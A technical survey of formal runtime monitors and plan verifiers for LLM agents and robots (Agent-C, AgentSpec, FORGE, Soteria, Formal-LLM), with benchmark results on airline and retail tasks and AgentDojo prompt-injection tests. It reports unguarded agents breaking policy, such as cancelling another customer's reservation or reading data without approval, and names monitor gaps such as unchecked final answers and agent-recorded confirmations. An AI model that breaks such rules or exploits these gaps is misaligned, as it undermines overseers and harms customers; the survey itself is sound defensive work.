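Robot controllers often have to respect distances and speeds, for which a plain "true" or "false" is too coarse. Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to numerical quantities and adds time limits to its operators. The formula

G[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5)

requires the distance d from a staircase to stay at or above half a metre for the next 10 seconds. Such a formula also has a robustness value, which here is the smallest value of d − 0.5 along the path. If the robot comes no closer than 0.6 metres, the robustness is 0.1. If it comes within 0.4 metres, the robustness is −0.1 and the path breaks the rule.

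SafeDec (Kapoor et al., 2025) applies these formulas to robot models that generate their actions as tokens. It simulates candidate actions with a model of the robot's motion and evaluates the formula on the predicted path. One version masks every action whose path violates the formula, and the other raises or lowers each action's probability according to its robustness.

Masking keeps the robot within the rule as long as the motion model is accurate and a safe action remains available at every step. With reweighting, an unsafe action can still be chosen if its original probability is high enough, but the robot can favour actions that leave a wider margin. This is useful near a staircase, where a distance of 0.49 metres is almost as good as 0.5. It is much less useful for airline rules such as a 24-hour cancellation window. The time left in the window is also a margin, but a customer who asks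 five minutes too late has missed the deadline just as much as one who asks a week later.

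## Checking each tool call before it runs

A program that checks each finished tool call needs only the model's text, whereas masks and lookahead mostly require control over the model's token probabilities, which a developer who rents a model doesn't have. The program can also evaluate a first-order rule without turning it into an automaton. Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues released in December 2025, can apply the same rules during decoding or from outside the model, so comparing the two versions shows how much control over decoding helps.

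### Five predicates

Agent-C records every tool call as an event with four parts: the tool's name, its arguments, facts it read from the tools' data just before the call, and the result. Rules about these events use five predicates, which the developer can combine with "and", "or" and "not". P and P′ stand for tools, and φ for conditions on values.

| Predicate | What the trace must satisfy | Example |
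|---|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | Every call to P satisfies φ | No booking has more than five passengers |
| Exists(P, φ) | At least one call to P satisfies φ | Every session includes a lookup of the customer's profile |
| Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | If the agent calls P and φ₁ holds, an earlier call to P′ satisfies φ₂ | A flown-status check precedes every cancellation |
| After(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | If the agent calls P and φ₁ holds, a later call to P′ satisfies φ₂ | The agent logs every cancellation |
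| Seq(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | The trace contains a call to P and a later call to P′ that satisfy the conditions | Every session opens a case file and later closes one |

Seq resembles Before but is unconditional. Seq(check, cancel) would require the agent to cancel something in every session, even when a customer only asks about baggage.

In this notation, the flown-status rule could read:

Before(cancel(rid = r₁), True, check(rid = r₂), r₁ = r₂ ∧ output = "true")

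The "True" means that the rule applies to all cancellations. Agent-C translates the rule into the same first-order formula as before, so it still accepts an outdated check. The developer can prevent this by adding a condition on the tools' data, because Agent-C can call read-only functions such as *unflown* at the moment of the cancellation.

Chaining two Before rules can say more than the developer intended. Suppose the airline wants the agent to look up the reservation, then check the flown status, then cancel. Leaving out the conditions, the obvious encoding is:

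Before(cancel, check) ∧ Before(check, lookup)

Every cancellation now has a check before it and a lookup before that. But the second rule covers all checks, including those that have nothing to do with a cancellation. If a customer only wants to know whether a trip counts as flown, Agent-C blocks the check until the agent has looked up the reservation. That is a minor nuisance here. If the middle step were a calculator, though, the agent couldn't do any arithmetic before looking up a reservation. First-order logic can restrict the requirement to cancellations by nesting it:

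∀c : Cancel. ∃k : Check. k ≺ c ∧ ∃l : Lookup. l ≺ k

Agent-C's grammar has no equivalent, because the conditions inside a predicate can compare values but cannot contain another temporal predicate.

The language also lets only Before refer to a tool's output, and only to the output of an earlier call. It therefore cannot fully express the rule that the agent must close every ticket it opens, because the ticket number first appears in the output of the opening call and After can compare only arguments.

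Rules about consent need an extra mechanism, because no database records that the customer said "yes". Kamath and colleagues added a tool called *action_confirmed*, which only records the approval in the trace, and their rules require a call to it before any change. But the agent makes that call itself, so the rule guarantees only that the agent recorded a confirmation. A model that misunderstood the customer could record one that never happened.

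### From a proposed call to a verdict

With an open-weight model, Agent-C handles each tool call as follows:

1. The model generates a tool name. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C treats this as an attempt to end the session.
2. The model generates the arguments one by one. If a value has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model tries again.
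3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C runs the read-only functions that the rules for this tool need.
4. It appends the call and those facts to the trace, and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
5. The solver Z3 decides whether the formula can be true.
6. If it can, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool name, and the model generates a new one, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.

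If the model produces no acceptable call within a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C inserts a call to a dummy tool that returns an error message. The message becomes part of the model's input, so the model can take it into account in its next proposal.

With τ for the extended trace and Ψ for all the rules, the solver's task in step 5 is to decide whether

⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧

is satisfiable. In words, there must be some finished trace that begins with τ and satisfies every rule. Requiring that *every* continuation comply would be too strict, because almost any trace has a continuation in which the agent does something forbidden.

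Three versions of the airline example show how this works:

| Trace so far | Proposed call | What the solver finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up RES123 | Cancel RES123 | The trace has no check, and no later call can supply an earlier one | Rejected |
| Look up RES123, check RES456: "true" | Cancel RES123 | The only check is for a different reservation | Rejected |
| Look up RES123, check RES123: "true" | Cancel RES123 | The check matches, and the session could end here | Accepted |

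In the first two cases, the model often proposes the missing check next. No rule restricts the check, so it runs, and if the result is "true", the cancellation passes on the next attempt.

Agent-C works during decoding, but its solver runs only on complete calls and the policy is not used to mask tokens, so the method is closer to rejection sampling. An agent that has begun a cancellation is therefore less likely to be forced into cancelling the wrong trip than it would be under a mask. When Agent-C rejects a call, it deletes the tool name as well as the arguments, so the model can return to the check.

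### What the proofs cover

Kamath and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. First, if the trace complies with the rules and Agent-C accepts a call, the trace still complies after that call is added. Second, every run that ends normally complied with the rules at every step.

In the solver's sense used here, "complies" means that a compliant ending is still logically possible, even if the agent and the tools could never reach it. This is enough for a safety property such as the flown-status rule. Agent-C never accepts a premature cancellation, because it would rule out every compliant ending.

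Obligations are different. Suppose the airline also requires the agent to log every cancellation:

After(cancel(rid = r₁), True, log(rid = r₂), r₁ = r₂)

The agent cancels RES123 after a proper check. Agent-C accepts the call because a log entry could still follow, but the agent then says goodbye without logging anything. Once Agent-C adds its end marker, the solver finds that the formula can no longer be true. The run ends in an error state, but the trip stays cancelled and the log entry is missing. The second theorem doesn't cover such runs, so Agent-C detects an unmet obligation but doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet it.

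A solver can also fail to reach an answer. Kamath and colleagues gave Z3 two minutes per query. The algorithm accepts a call only if the solver confirms that the formula can be true, so a timeout blocks the call. This prevents a possible violation of the rule but may also block a legitimate request.

### Results on the retail and airline tasks

The tests used the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer and three runs per experiment. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with an agent that had no guardrail and with two other guardrails. The first, DynaGuard, is a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each call. The second is the rule-based monitor from Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025). All three guardrails blocked a forbidden call and returned an error message.

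With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every test. On the ordinary tasks with the three open-weight models, it was 65–86% with AgentSpec, 66–80% with DynaGuard and 23–38% with no guardrail. Agent-C's own figure is again almost automatic, so the comparison rests on compliant success:

| Tasks and model | Agent-C | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | No guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 53.3% | 37.4% | 9.6% | 25.5% |
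| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 52.8% | 32.0% | 8.4% | 17.5% |
| Retail, Qwen3-8B | 42.1% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.8% | 38.7% | 17.0% | 17.3% |
| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 35.2% | 34.0% | 24.0% | 14.7% |
| Airline, Qwen3-8B | 39.3% | 26.7% | 16.8% | 12.0% |

Agent-C has a large lead in retail. In airline, it is ahead when using the smallest model, about level when using the middle one, and slightly behind AgentSpec when using the largest. That last gap is one or two tasks out of 50, so it probably means little. Agent-C's airline score is also, oddly, higher with the 8B model than with the 32B model, which probably means little for the same reason.

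The comparison with AgentSpec depends partly on how the rules for each system were written. Kamath and colleagues encoded the policies for both systems themselves, and report that AgentSpec failed to enforce the restrictions on cancellations and let an agent request the details of another customer's order. But AgentSpec's conditions are functions that the developer supplies, and a function that looks up the owner of an order would presumably have caught the second error.

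Guardrails changed less for the commercial models, which the researchers ran with and without Agent-C only:

| Tasks and model | Conformance without | Compliant success without | Compliant success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

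On the airline tasks, Agent-C cut the share of Claude's runs that broke a rule from 30% to zero, but the share that completed the task without breaking a rule rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Most of the runs that would otherwise have broken a rule seem to have followed the rules but still failed the task.

The benefit was clearer when the customer was trying to cheat. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 such tasks for each domain. For example, the customer might want to cancel someone else's reservation. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail runs and 11.8% of the airline runs. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request. AgentSpec also prevented all harm in four of its six tests, but let through 14.3% of the harmful airline requests with the 8B model.

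The checks slow the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guardrail. The relative slowdown is larger for a faster model: a retail task with Qwen3-14B took 272 seconds with Agent-C and 130 without it. Agent-C hardly changed memory use, whereas DynaGuard needed memory for a second model.

### Backtracking and reprompting

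Backtracking means deleting part of an output and continuing from there. With closed models, Agent-C has to reprompt instead, starting again from the full input. Both versions check the finished call in the same way, so they have the same guarantee.

Kamath and colleagues ran both versions with Qwen3-8B to measure the difference. The token counts are averages per invocation of the agent.

| | Retail, backtracking | Retail, reprompting | Airline, backtracking | Airline, reprompting |
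|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compliant success | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Rejected output tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Backtracking equals the alternative on the safety measure and is better on all the others. It wastes far fewer tokens because it keeps the acceptable part of the output and doesn't process the input again.

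The waste may also occur because the published algorithm starts each new attempt from the same input and provides the error message only once the attempts have run out. At a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses its most probable token, it would tend to propose the same forbidden call repeatedly. A developer who has to reprompt should probably add the reason for the rejection after the first failure.

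### An agent restricted by temporal logic

Rejection sampling also works with temporal logic rules, which need not come from a company policy. Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, used such rules to stop their agent, Autogrammar, from wasting time. Autogrammar writes the grammars that constrained decoding needs. Many cloud services have their own query languages with no public grammar, so Autogrammar tries to infer one from the documentation and from logs of queries that succeeded or failed.

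Cheang and colleagues describe the agent as a Kripke structure, a set of states with permitted transitions between them. At each step the language model picks one of a few actions, such as proposing a grammar, testing it on the examples, changing the set of examples, or returning a final answer. If the choice would break a temporal rule, the software rejects it and asks the model to choose again. One of the rules, in simplified notation, is:

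∀x. G(eval(x) → X(¬eval(x) W changed))

As before, G means "always"; X means "from the next step", and W means "until, if ever". Once the agent has tested grammar x, it may not test x again until the set of examples has changed. When the agent's time is up, another rule forces it to return a grammar at the next step.

Adding the efficiency rules while keeping the rest of the agent the same cut the running time by a factor of 3.8. Precision (the share of positive verdicts that were right) hardly changed for any of the three query languages. Recall (the share of relevant cases found) held up for two of them but fell from 0.56 to 0.18 for Amazon's CloudWatch language. The time limit may explain both the shorter running time and the lower recall, since it can stop the agent before it finishes improving a grammar.

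Autogrammar must also never train on the test data. Cheang and colleagues didn't need to check the agent's calls to enforce this, because none of its tools can read that data. If an agent can do a task without a tool, leaving the tool out is simpler and safer than monitoring its use.

### Triggers and interventions in AgentSpec

Monitors that run entirely outside the model are easier to add to an existing agent. In AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues, a rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. In their main example, an agent can send money, and a transfer triggers a rule to ask the user for confirmation if the recipient isn't a family member. For the airline, a cancellation would trigger a rule to stop unless the trip is known to be unflown.

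A rule can stop the action, ask the user, run a predefined action such as the missing flown-status check, or prompt the language model to examine its own plan. Self-examination is much weaker than the other options because it relies on the model that made the mistake to detect it.

AgentSpec's rule language has no operators for the order of events. If a rule depends on the agent's history, the developer has to write a condition in ordinary code that searches that history. This makes AgentSpec flexible, but the language doesn't help verify that code.

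Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household robots, and that the checks took milliseconds. This is consistent with the 76 extra seconds per task in the tests by Kamath and colleagues, because an agent whose call is refused needs further model calls to find another way.

### Four gates and their effect on task success

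*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that a monitor increased the number of tasks completed by the airline agent of τ²-Bench, even though a monitor can only refuse calls. The benchmark judges a run by the final state of the database. The booking software accepts forbidden changes, and after the agent makes one, the database is wrong and the task usually can't be rescued. With the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures were of this kind, with no error from any tool.

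Their monitor consists of four short functions, called gates. Each takes the proposed call and the current database, and returns "allow" or "reject" with a reason. One gate blocks cancellations that break the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flown segments. The others block wrong baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to a record that the agent hasn't read.

With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repetition with 750 new runs on the same tasks gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks in all five attempts, compared with 8% without gates. The improvement was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something at least once. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could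 be due to chance.

Reddy and colleagues then examined each gate in the main suite and a fifth they had tried but left out. They counted a block as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution contains the blocked call.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked wrongly | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 | +3 |
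| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 | +4 |
| Basic economy (left out) | 18 | 3 | +6 |

The baggage gate was nearly always wrong, and because it is deterministic, it repeats the same mistake every time. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain, which is plausible given its 161 correct blocks. However, removing it from the suite of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, compared with a total gain of 12. Removing the passenger gate, which never made a mistake, raised success by 4 points. Differences of a few points between versions of the suite are therefore probably mostly noise.

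One task, in which a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids, shows why the check should use the database. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the cancellation gate and in at most 1 of 16 without it. A better prompt might not help, because the model may know the rule but be wrong about the facts.

The agent may also fail to recover from a block. In another task, it kept triggering the same gate and failed all five times. If a gate crashes, the call goes through, because Reddy and colleagues wanted to avoid accidentally blocking legitimate calls. Agent-C instead blocks the call when its solver fails. Blocking by default seems wiser for an irreversible action such as a cancellation.

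The gates did not help in τ²-Bench's retail domain, where success on eight tasks fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37. The retail tools check most of their own conditions and return an error if a call is forbidden, so the gates were redundant, and a bug in one gate blocked some corrected calls. Agent-C's large gains in retail were measured differently. Reddy and colleagues check only the final database, so a run succeeds even if the agent opens an order before identifying the customer, as long as it then processes the order correctly. Kamath and colleagues count that run as a failure, so much of Agent-C's gain in retail could come from making the agent identify customers first.

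Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the policy and tested them on only one set of airline tasks. They didn't test whether stating the gated rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Part of the gain may come from the reasons the gates return, which tell the agent what to fix.

### Rules about what influenced a call

A gate can decide from the current state, and Agent-C from the order of calls, but some rules depend on where the agent's information came from. Sending an email is fine if the text is based on a public document. It may be a leak if the agent has also read a secret file and a document from a stranger. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, is built for such rules. It records messages, tool calls and results as nodes in a graph, and draws an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. Its rules are in Datalog,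 where ":-" means "if":

Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).

Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e′), Tainted(e′).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The second rule is recursive, so taint passes along dependency chains of any length. Similar rules define HasSecret. The third rule blocks an external message that is both tainted and based on secret data. If one rule allows a call and another denies it, the call is blocked.

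The graph also covers systems in which several agents work at the same time and no single order of events is meaningful. One test used five agents that search for links between drugs and health problems. Before an agent may read US Food and Drug Administration drug labels, a supervisor must approve it in the same session. A plain Before rule would accept any earlier approval, so FORGE's rule follows the graph back to an approval for the current session. The agents read labels without permission 40 times in 15 runs without enforcement, and never with FORGE. All the answers were correct in both conditions, and FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

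FORGE's guarantee requires the monitor to intercept every relevant action and the graph to contain every relevant influence. Extra edges in the graph are safe, but they can make the monitor block actions unnecessarily. FORGE assumes that a model's message depends on everything in its input, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. A single untrusted document can therefore taint all of the agent's later actions.

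Results on AgentDojo's prompt-injection tasks show the drawbacks of this approach. All four versions of the agent in the table used GPT-4o and a simple defence, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model selects the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
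| FORGE with information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The information-flow rules block any consequential action once untrusted text is in the agent's input, so the agent fails most of its ordinary tasks. The provenance rules instead check whether the user asked for this particular action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. They stop almost as many attacks and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks is still about 21 percentage points lower than with no additional defence. Selecting tools in advance reduces task completion much less, and a developer who can accept a few successful attacks might prefer it.

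On τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the average success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline result varied by model. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. Reddy and colleagues also tested their gates with GPT-5.2, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Their result was only just statistically significant, but the two teams found similar gains with different rules and different simulated customers, so blocking forbidden changes probably helps GPT-5.2 complete airline tasks.

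Speed is not an obstacle. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's side.

### When an outside monitor is enough

A monitor outside the model is enough to enforce a safety rule if every action that could break the rule passes through the monitor and the verdict depends only on the call, the trace and data that the monitor can read. The version of Agent-C that reprompts the model kept its rules as reliably as the version that controls decoding. Controlling decoding raised compliant success by 3 to 6 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and reduced the number of tokens. This advantage is probably smaller for stronger models, which propose fewer forbidden calls.

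Many rules don't need a trace. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, systems like Amazon's permission language Cedar decide mainly from the user's identity, group memberships and the properties of the resource. A Cedar rule could block the cancellation of a flown trip if the airline's software supplied the flown status as a property of the reservation. It could require an earlier confirmation only if the software supplied that too. A test inside the booking service would also cover cancellations by employees and other programs.

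Monitoring tool calls isn't enough if the agent can do harm with words. In the AgentDojo tests with FORGE, all the attacks that truly succeeded worked through the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE didn't check. A monitor also does little for customers if the model can't recover from a refusal, as when the same gate kept blocking the agent until the agent failed.

Finally, a refusal can come too late. If the agent books a replacement for RES123 and only then finds that the customer has already flown part of the original trip, the monitor will be right to allow the booking and to refuse to cancel RES123. The customer will have paid for both trips, even though the agent broke no rule.

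## Planning within the rules before any tool runs

To catch problems such as the double payment, a developer can apply the rules to the agent's plan before any tool runs.

Software can keep a plan within the rules in three ways. It can query the policy engine for what is permitted and pass the answer to the planner. It can build the plan with an automaton that limits the planner to permitted steps. Or it can verify a finished plan and return any faults to the planner for repair.

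### Asking the policy engine first

Cedar, a language for access permissions, normally decides complete requests, such as an agent's request to cancel reservation RES123. Before planning, the agent may not yet have identified which reservation the customer means. Partial evaluation handles such incomplete requests. The policy engine fills in the available facts, simplifies the policy, and returns the condition it could not decide, called the residual.

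Suppose the airline's policy permits a cancellation under three conditions (in simplified notation):

agent.may_cancel ∧ resv.owner = agent.customer ∧ resv.flown = false

The engine knows that this agent may cancel trips and that it is serving customer u42. The reservation is still unknown. Filling in the known facts gives

true ∧ resv.owner = u42 ∧ resv.flown = false

and dropping the "true" leaves the residual:

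resv.owner = u42 ∧ resv.flown = false

The software adds this condition to the planner's input, so the planner can put a lookup and a flown-status check before the cancellation. If the agent had no permission to cancel trips, the condition would simplify to "false" for every reservation, and the planner could leave cancellations out.

Real policies usually consist of many rules. Cedar's rules either permit or forbid, and one "forbid" that applies overrides every "permit". Partial evaluation in Cedar classifies each rule as satisfied, not satisfied or residual, and can leave the overall decision open. Once the planner has chosen a reservation, Cedar can evaluate the residuals on the concrete request to reach a final decision.

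A partial request to Cedar must still name the action and the types of the principal (whoever makes the request) and the resource, and its context must be either fully known or fully unknown. If the context holds both the current time and the customer's confirmation, the developer can't supply the time and leave the confirmation open. Cedar has a separate kind of query that leaves the action open and lists the actions that might be allowed. A developer could use it to choose the agent's tools. Cedar's developers still mark partial evaluation as experimental.

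The blog post *Beyond Denial* demonstrates the idea with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The agent has to create a small text file, and the policy permits writing only in two temporary directories. Without the query, the agent tries a protected system directory, gets a refusal, and succeeds on its second attempt. With the query, its prompt includes the permitted directories and it chooses one straight away, though every write still goes through a check at run time. The demonstration includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how often a model would follow such a hint.

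A residual can also filter data. In *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), an application turns the residual into a database filter, so a search returns only documents that the user may read. This is stronger because the model can't reveal a document that never reaches its input. The airline could likewise use the residual above to show the planner only u42's unflown reservations, but the agent could then no longer explain to a customer why a flown trip is missing from the list.

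Asking first adds little overhead and works for rules about the current state of a record, but not for rules about the order of calls, because the residual describes a reservation rather than a sequence of steps.

### Choosing from permitted steps

*Formal-LLM* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024), an early system, prevents the planner from writing a forbidden step. The developer writes the rules for a plan as a context-free grammar. A program then converts the grammar into a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack that records what is still unfinished.

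Their main test used tasks that combine image and text tools, where a typical error is to feed text to a tool that expects an image. With I for an image and T for a text, one of the rules is

I → A I | C T

Planning runs backwards from the desired result. If the task is to name the objects in a blurry grey photograph, the last step must produce text. A tool that answers questions about pictures can do this, but it needs both an image and a text as input. The automaton puts both on its stack and then searches for a way to obtain each. An image can come from an image-editing tool (A) applied to another image, or from an image generator (C) applied to a text.

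At every step, the program gives the language model the task, the plan so far and a numbered list of permitted tools. The model replies with a number. This also works with closed models.

The plan can still reach a dead end. Each tool may appear only once, to prevent endless plans, so the automaton may require a text when the plan already uses every tool that turns images into text. The program then goes back to the last step with an untried option. This search will find a valid plan if one exists.

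The table compares Formal-LLM with ordinary prompting that includes worked examples. The score measures how close the final output comes to the reference.

| Model | Valid plans, examples in prompt | Valid plans, Formal-LLM | Average score, examples in prompt | Average score, Formal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Claude 2 | 47% | 100% | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 100% | 0.47 | 0.49 |

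With GPT-4, almost a quarter more of the plans were valid, but the average score barely changed. On tasks where both the output and the reference were text, it fell from 0.63 to 0.51. As with a mask, the model still chooses among the valid options.

Li and colleagues encoded a flowchart for planning a trip and tested GPT-4 with it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips under many constraints. The share of fully correct plans rose from 0.6% to 9.2%. All the plans satisfied the constraints in the flowchart, but the rest still broke some other requirement of the benchmark.

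These models are long out of date, but the method is still reasonable for procedures whose steps a developer can list in advance. In one example, GPT-4 had to fit a day's activities between 10:00 and 20:00 but scheduled homework until 23:00. An automaton with one state per hour made that impossible. The method suits the airline less well because the plans it produces for the image and text tasks are fixed arrangements of tools, with no branch for a flown-status check that returns "false".

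### A plan with states and guards

*Soteria*, the system by He and colleagues, lets the model write the whole plan freely and verifies it afterwards. The plan must be written in a small language with exact meaning, as a set of states joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, usually a tool call, and may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true for the plan to take that transition.

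The faulty plan for cancelling RES123, which lacks the flown-status check, looks like this:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | resv = GetResv(rid) | Check age |
| Check age | hrs = HoursDiff(resv.created, now) | Apply rules |
| Apply rules | None | Cancel if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel(rid, reason) | Done |

"Done" and "not permitted" are end states.

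For steps that need judgement and have no exact rule, a plan can call a language model and state a condition the answer must meet. When the agent books a flight, for example, the model may choose among the search results, but every flight it chooses must have enough seats for all the passengers. The verifier assumes the condition will hold, and the software tests it when the step runs.

### What the verifier proves

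For every state s, the verifier builds a formula Σ(s) that describes all the values the plan's variables could have at that point. It starts from the plan's inputs and adds what each tool's contract guarantees about its result. In "apply rules", for instance, Σ combines the guarantees for the reservation lookup and the time calculation. The verifier then checks three properties:

- Every tool call must meet the tool's precondition P. If g is the guard on the call, this means Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
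- The plan must always be able to make progress. Some run must be able to reach each state, so Σ(s) must be satisfiable, and at least one guard must be true whenever the plan gets there: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.
- Every path to an end state must comply with the policy.

The faulty plan passes the progress check, because every number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24" instead, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the plan stuck, and the verifier would reject it.

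To check the policy, the verifier adds variables that exist only in the proof. A counter numbers the steps, and a log for each relevant tool stores the arguments and results of its calls. In terms of these logs, the flown-status rule requires every entry in the cancellation log to have an earlier entry in the log of flown-status checks with the same reservation ID and the result "true". Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove that this holds at both end states.

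On the path to "not permitted", the plan cancels nothing, so the rule holds. On the path to "done", the plan cancels once while the log of flown-status checks is empty, so the proof fails. The model gets a message naming the broken rule and can try again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

A correct plan needs both a call to the flown-status tool and a guard on its result, because the result can be "true" or "false" and the verifier checks both cases. The guard must allow the cancellation only after "true" and send every other case to "not permitted".

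The same kind of check could prevent the double payment. Suppose the airline adds a rule that every replacement booking must lead to the cancellation of the old trip:

∀b : BookReplacement. ∃c : Cancel. b ≺ c ∧ c.rid = b.old_rid

A monitor can't flag a violation when the agent makes the booking, because the cancellation could still follow. A plan that books first and checks afterwards ends with both trips booked if the check returns "false", so a verifier can reject it, and the model then has to move the check ahead of the booking.

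Long plans are harder to get right, so *Soteria* keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures, which a plan can call like tools. For a customer who wants to cancel and get a refund, the top-level plan calls the cancellation sub-plan, then the refund sub-plan, and includes a branch in case the cancellation isn't allowed. The verifier relies on each sub-plan's contract and doesn't recheck its inner steps. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The share that passed on the first attempt was 48.5% with sub-plans and 23.3% without.

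Apart from its reliance on correct tool contracts, the method has one notable limit: the verifier rejects any plan that contains a loop.

### How the plan helps after a refusal

During execution, the verified plan serves as the agent's list of remaining steps. Suppose the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor refuses the cancellation and reports that the flown-status check is missing. The agent can see from the plan that this check comes next, followed by the time calculation and the cancellation.

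Results also remove whole branches from the list. If the customer booked 26 hours ago, the guard for cancelling is false, and that branch disappears. The only branch left is "not permitted", so the agent has no reason to try the cancellation.

If the model can't produce a fully verified plan within its eight attempts, *Soteria* uses the best partly verified one. It adds a warning to the agent's prompt for each rule it couldn't prove the plan follows. The monitor still enforces those rules.

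Because the list isn't binding by default, the agent can handle side requests. A customer may ask it to cancel RES123 and also to look up RES456. That lookup isn't in the cancellation plan, but it breaks no rule, so the monitor allows it. *Soteria* also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in a fully verified plan, so it would refuse the lookup. Strict mode suits procedures in which any deviation would be dangerous, but it would frustrate most airline customers.

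### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested *Soteria* on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and terminals. They compared it with an agent without a guardrail and with AgentSpec, the contract-based monitor Agent Behavioral Contracts, and NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call. The table shows compliant success in percent. "Best other" is the highest result among these four.

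| Model | Airline: best other | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best other | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best other | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

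*Soteria*'s conformance was 100% throughout, which is again almost automatic, and no alternative exceeded 93%. Most of the gains in compliant success are large.

These figures come from one attempt per task, so some may be less reliable than they look. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. *Soteria* then averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For this model, the 10-point lead in the table probably comes from the extra retries, luck, or both.

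He and colleagues cite Agent-C, which had also reached 100% conformance, but didn't include it in their comparison. They translated *Soteria*'s rules for AgentSpec, yet agents using it still broke rules in 14% of the airline tasks with Opus and in a larger share with the other models. *Soteria* therefore beat monitors that let violations through, but we don't know how much it would gain over one that doesn't.

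The ablation on the airline tasks doesn't settle this question either, because it adds the parts one after another and the monitor comes last.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: compliant success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: compliant success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
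| With verification and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
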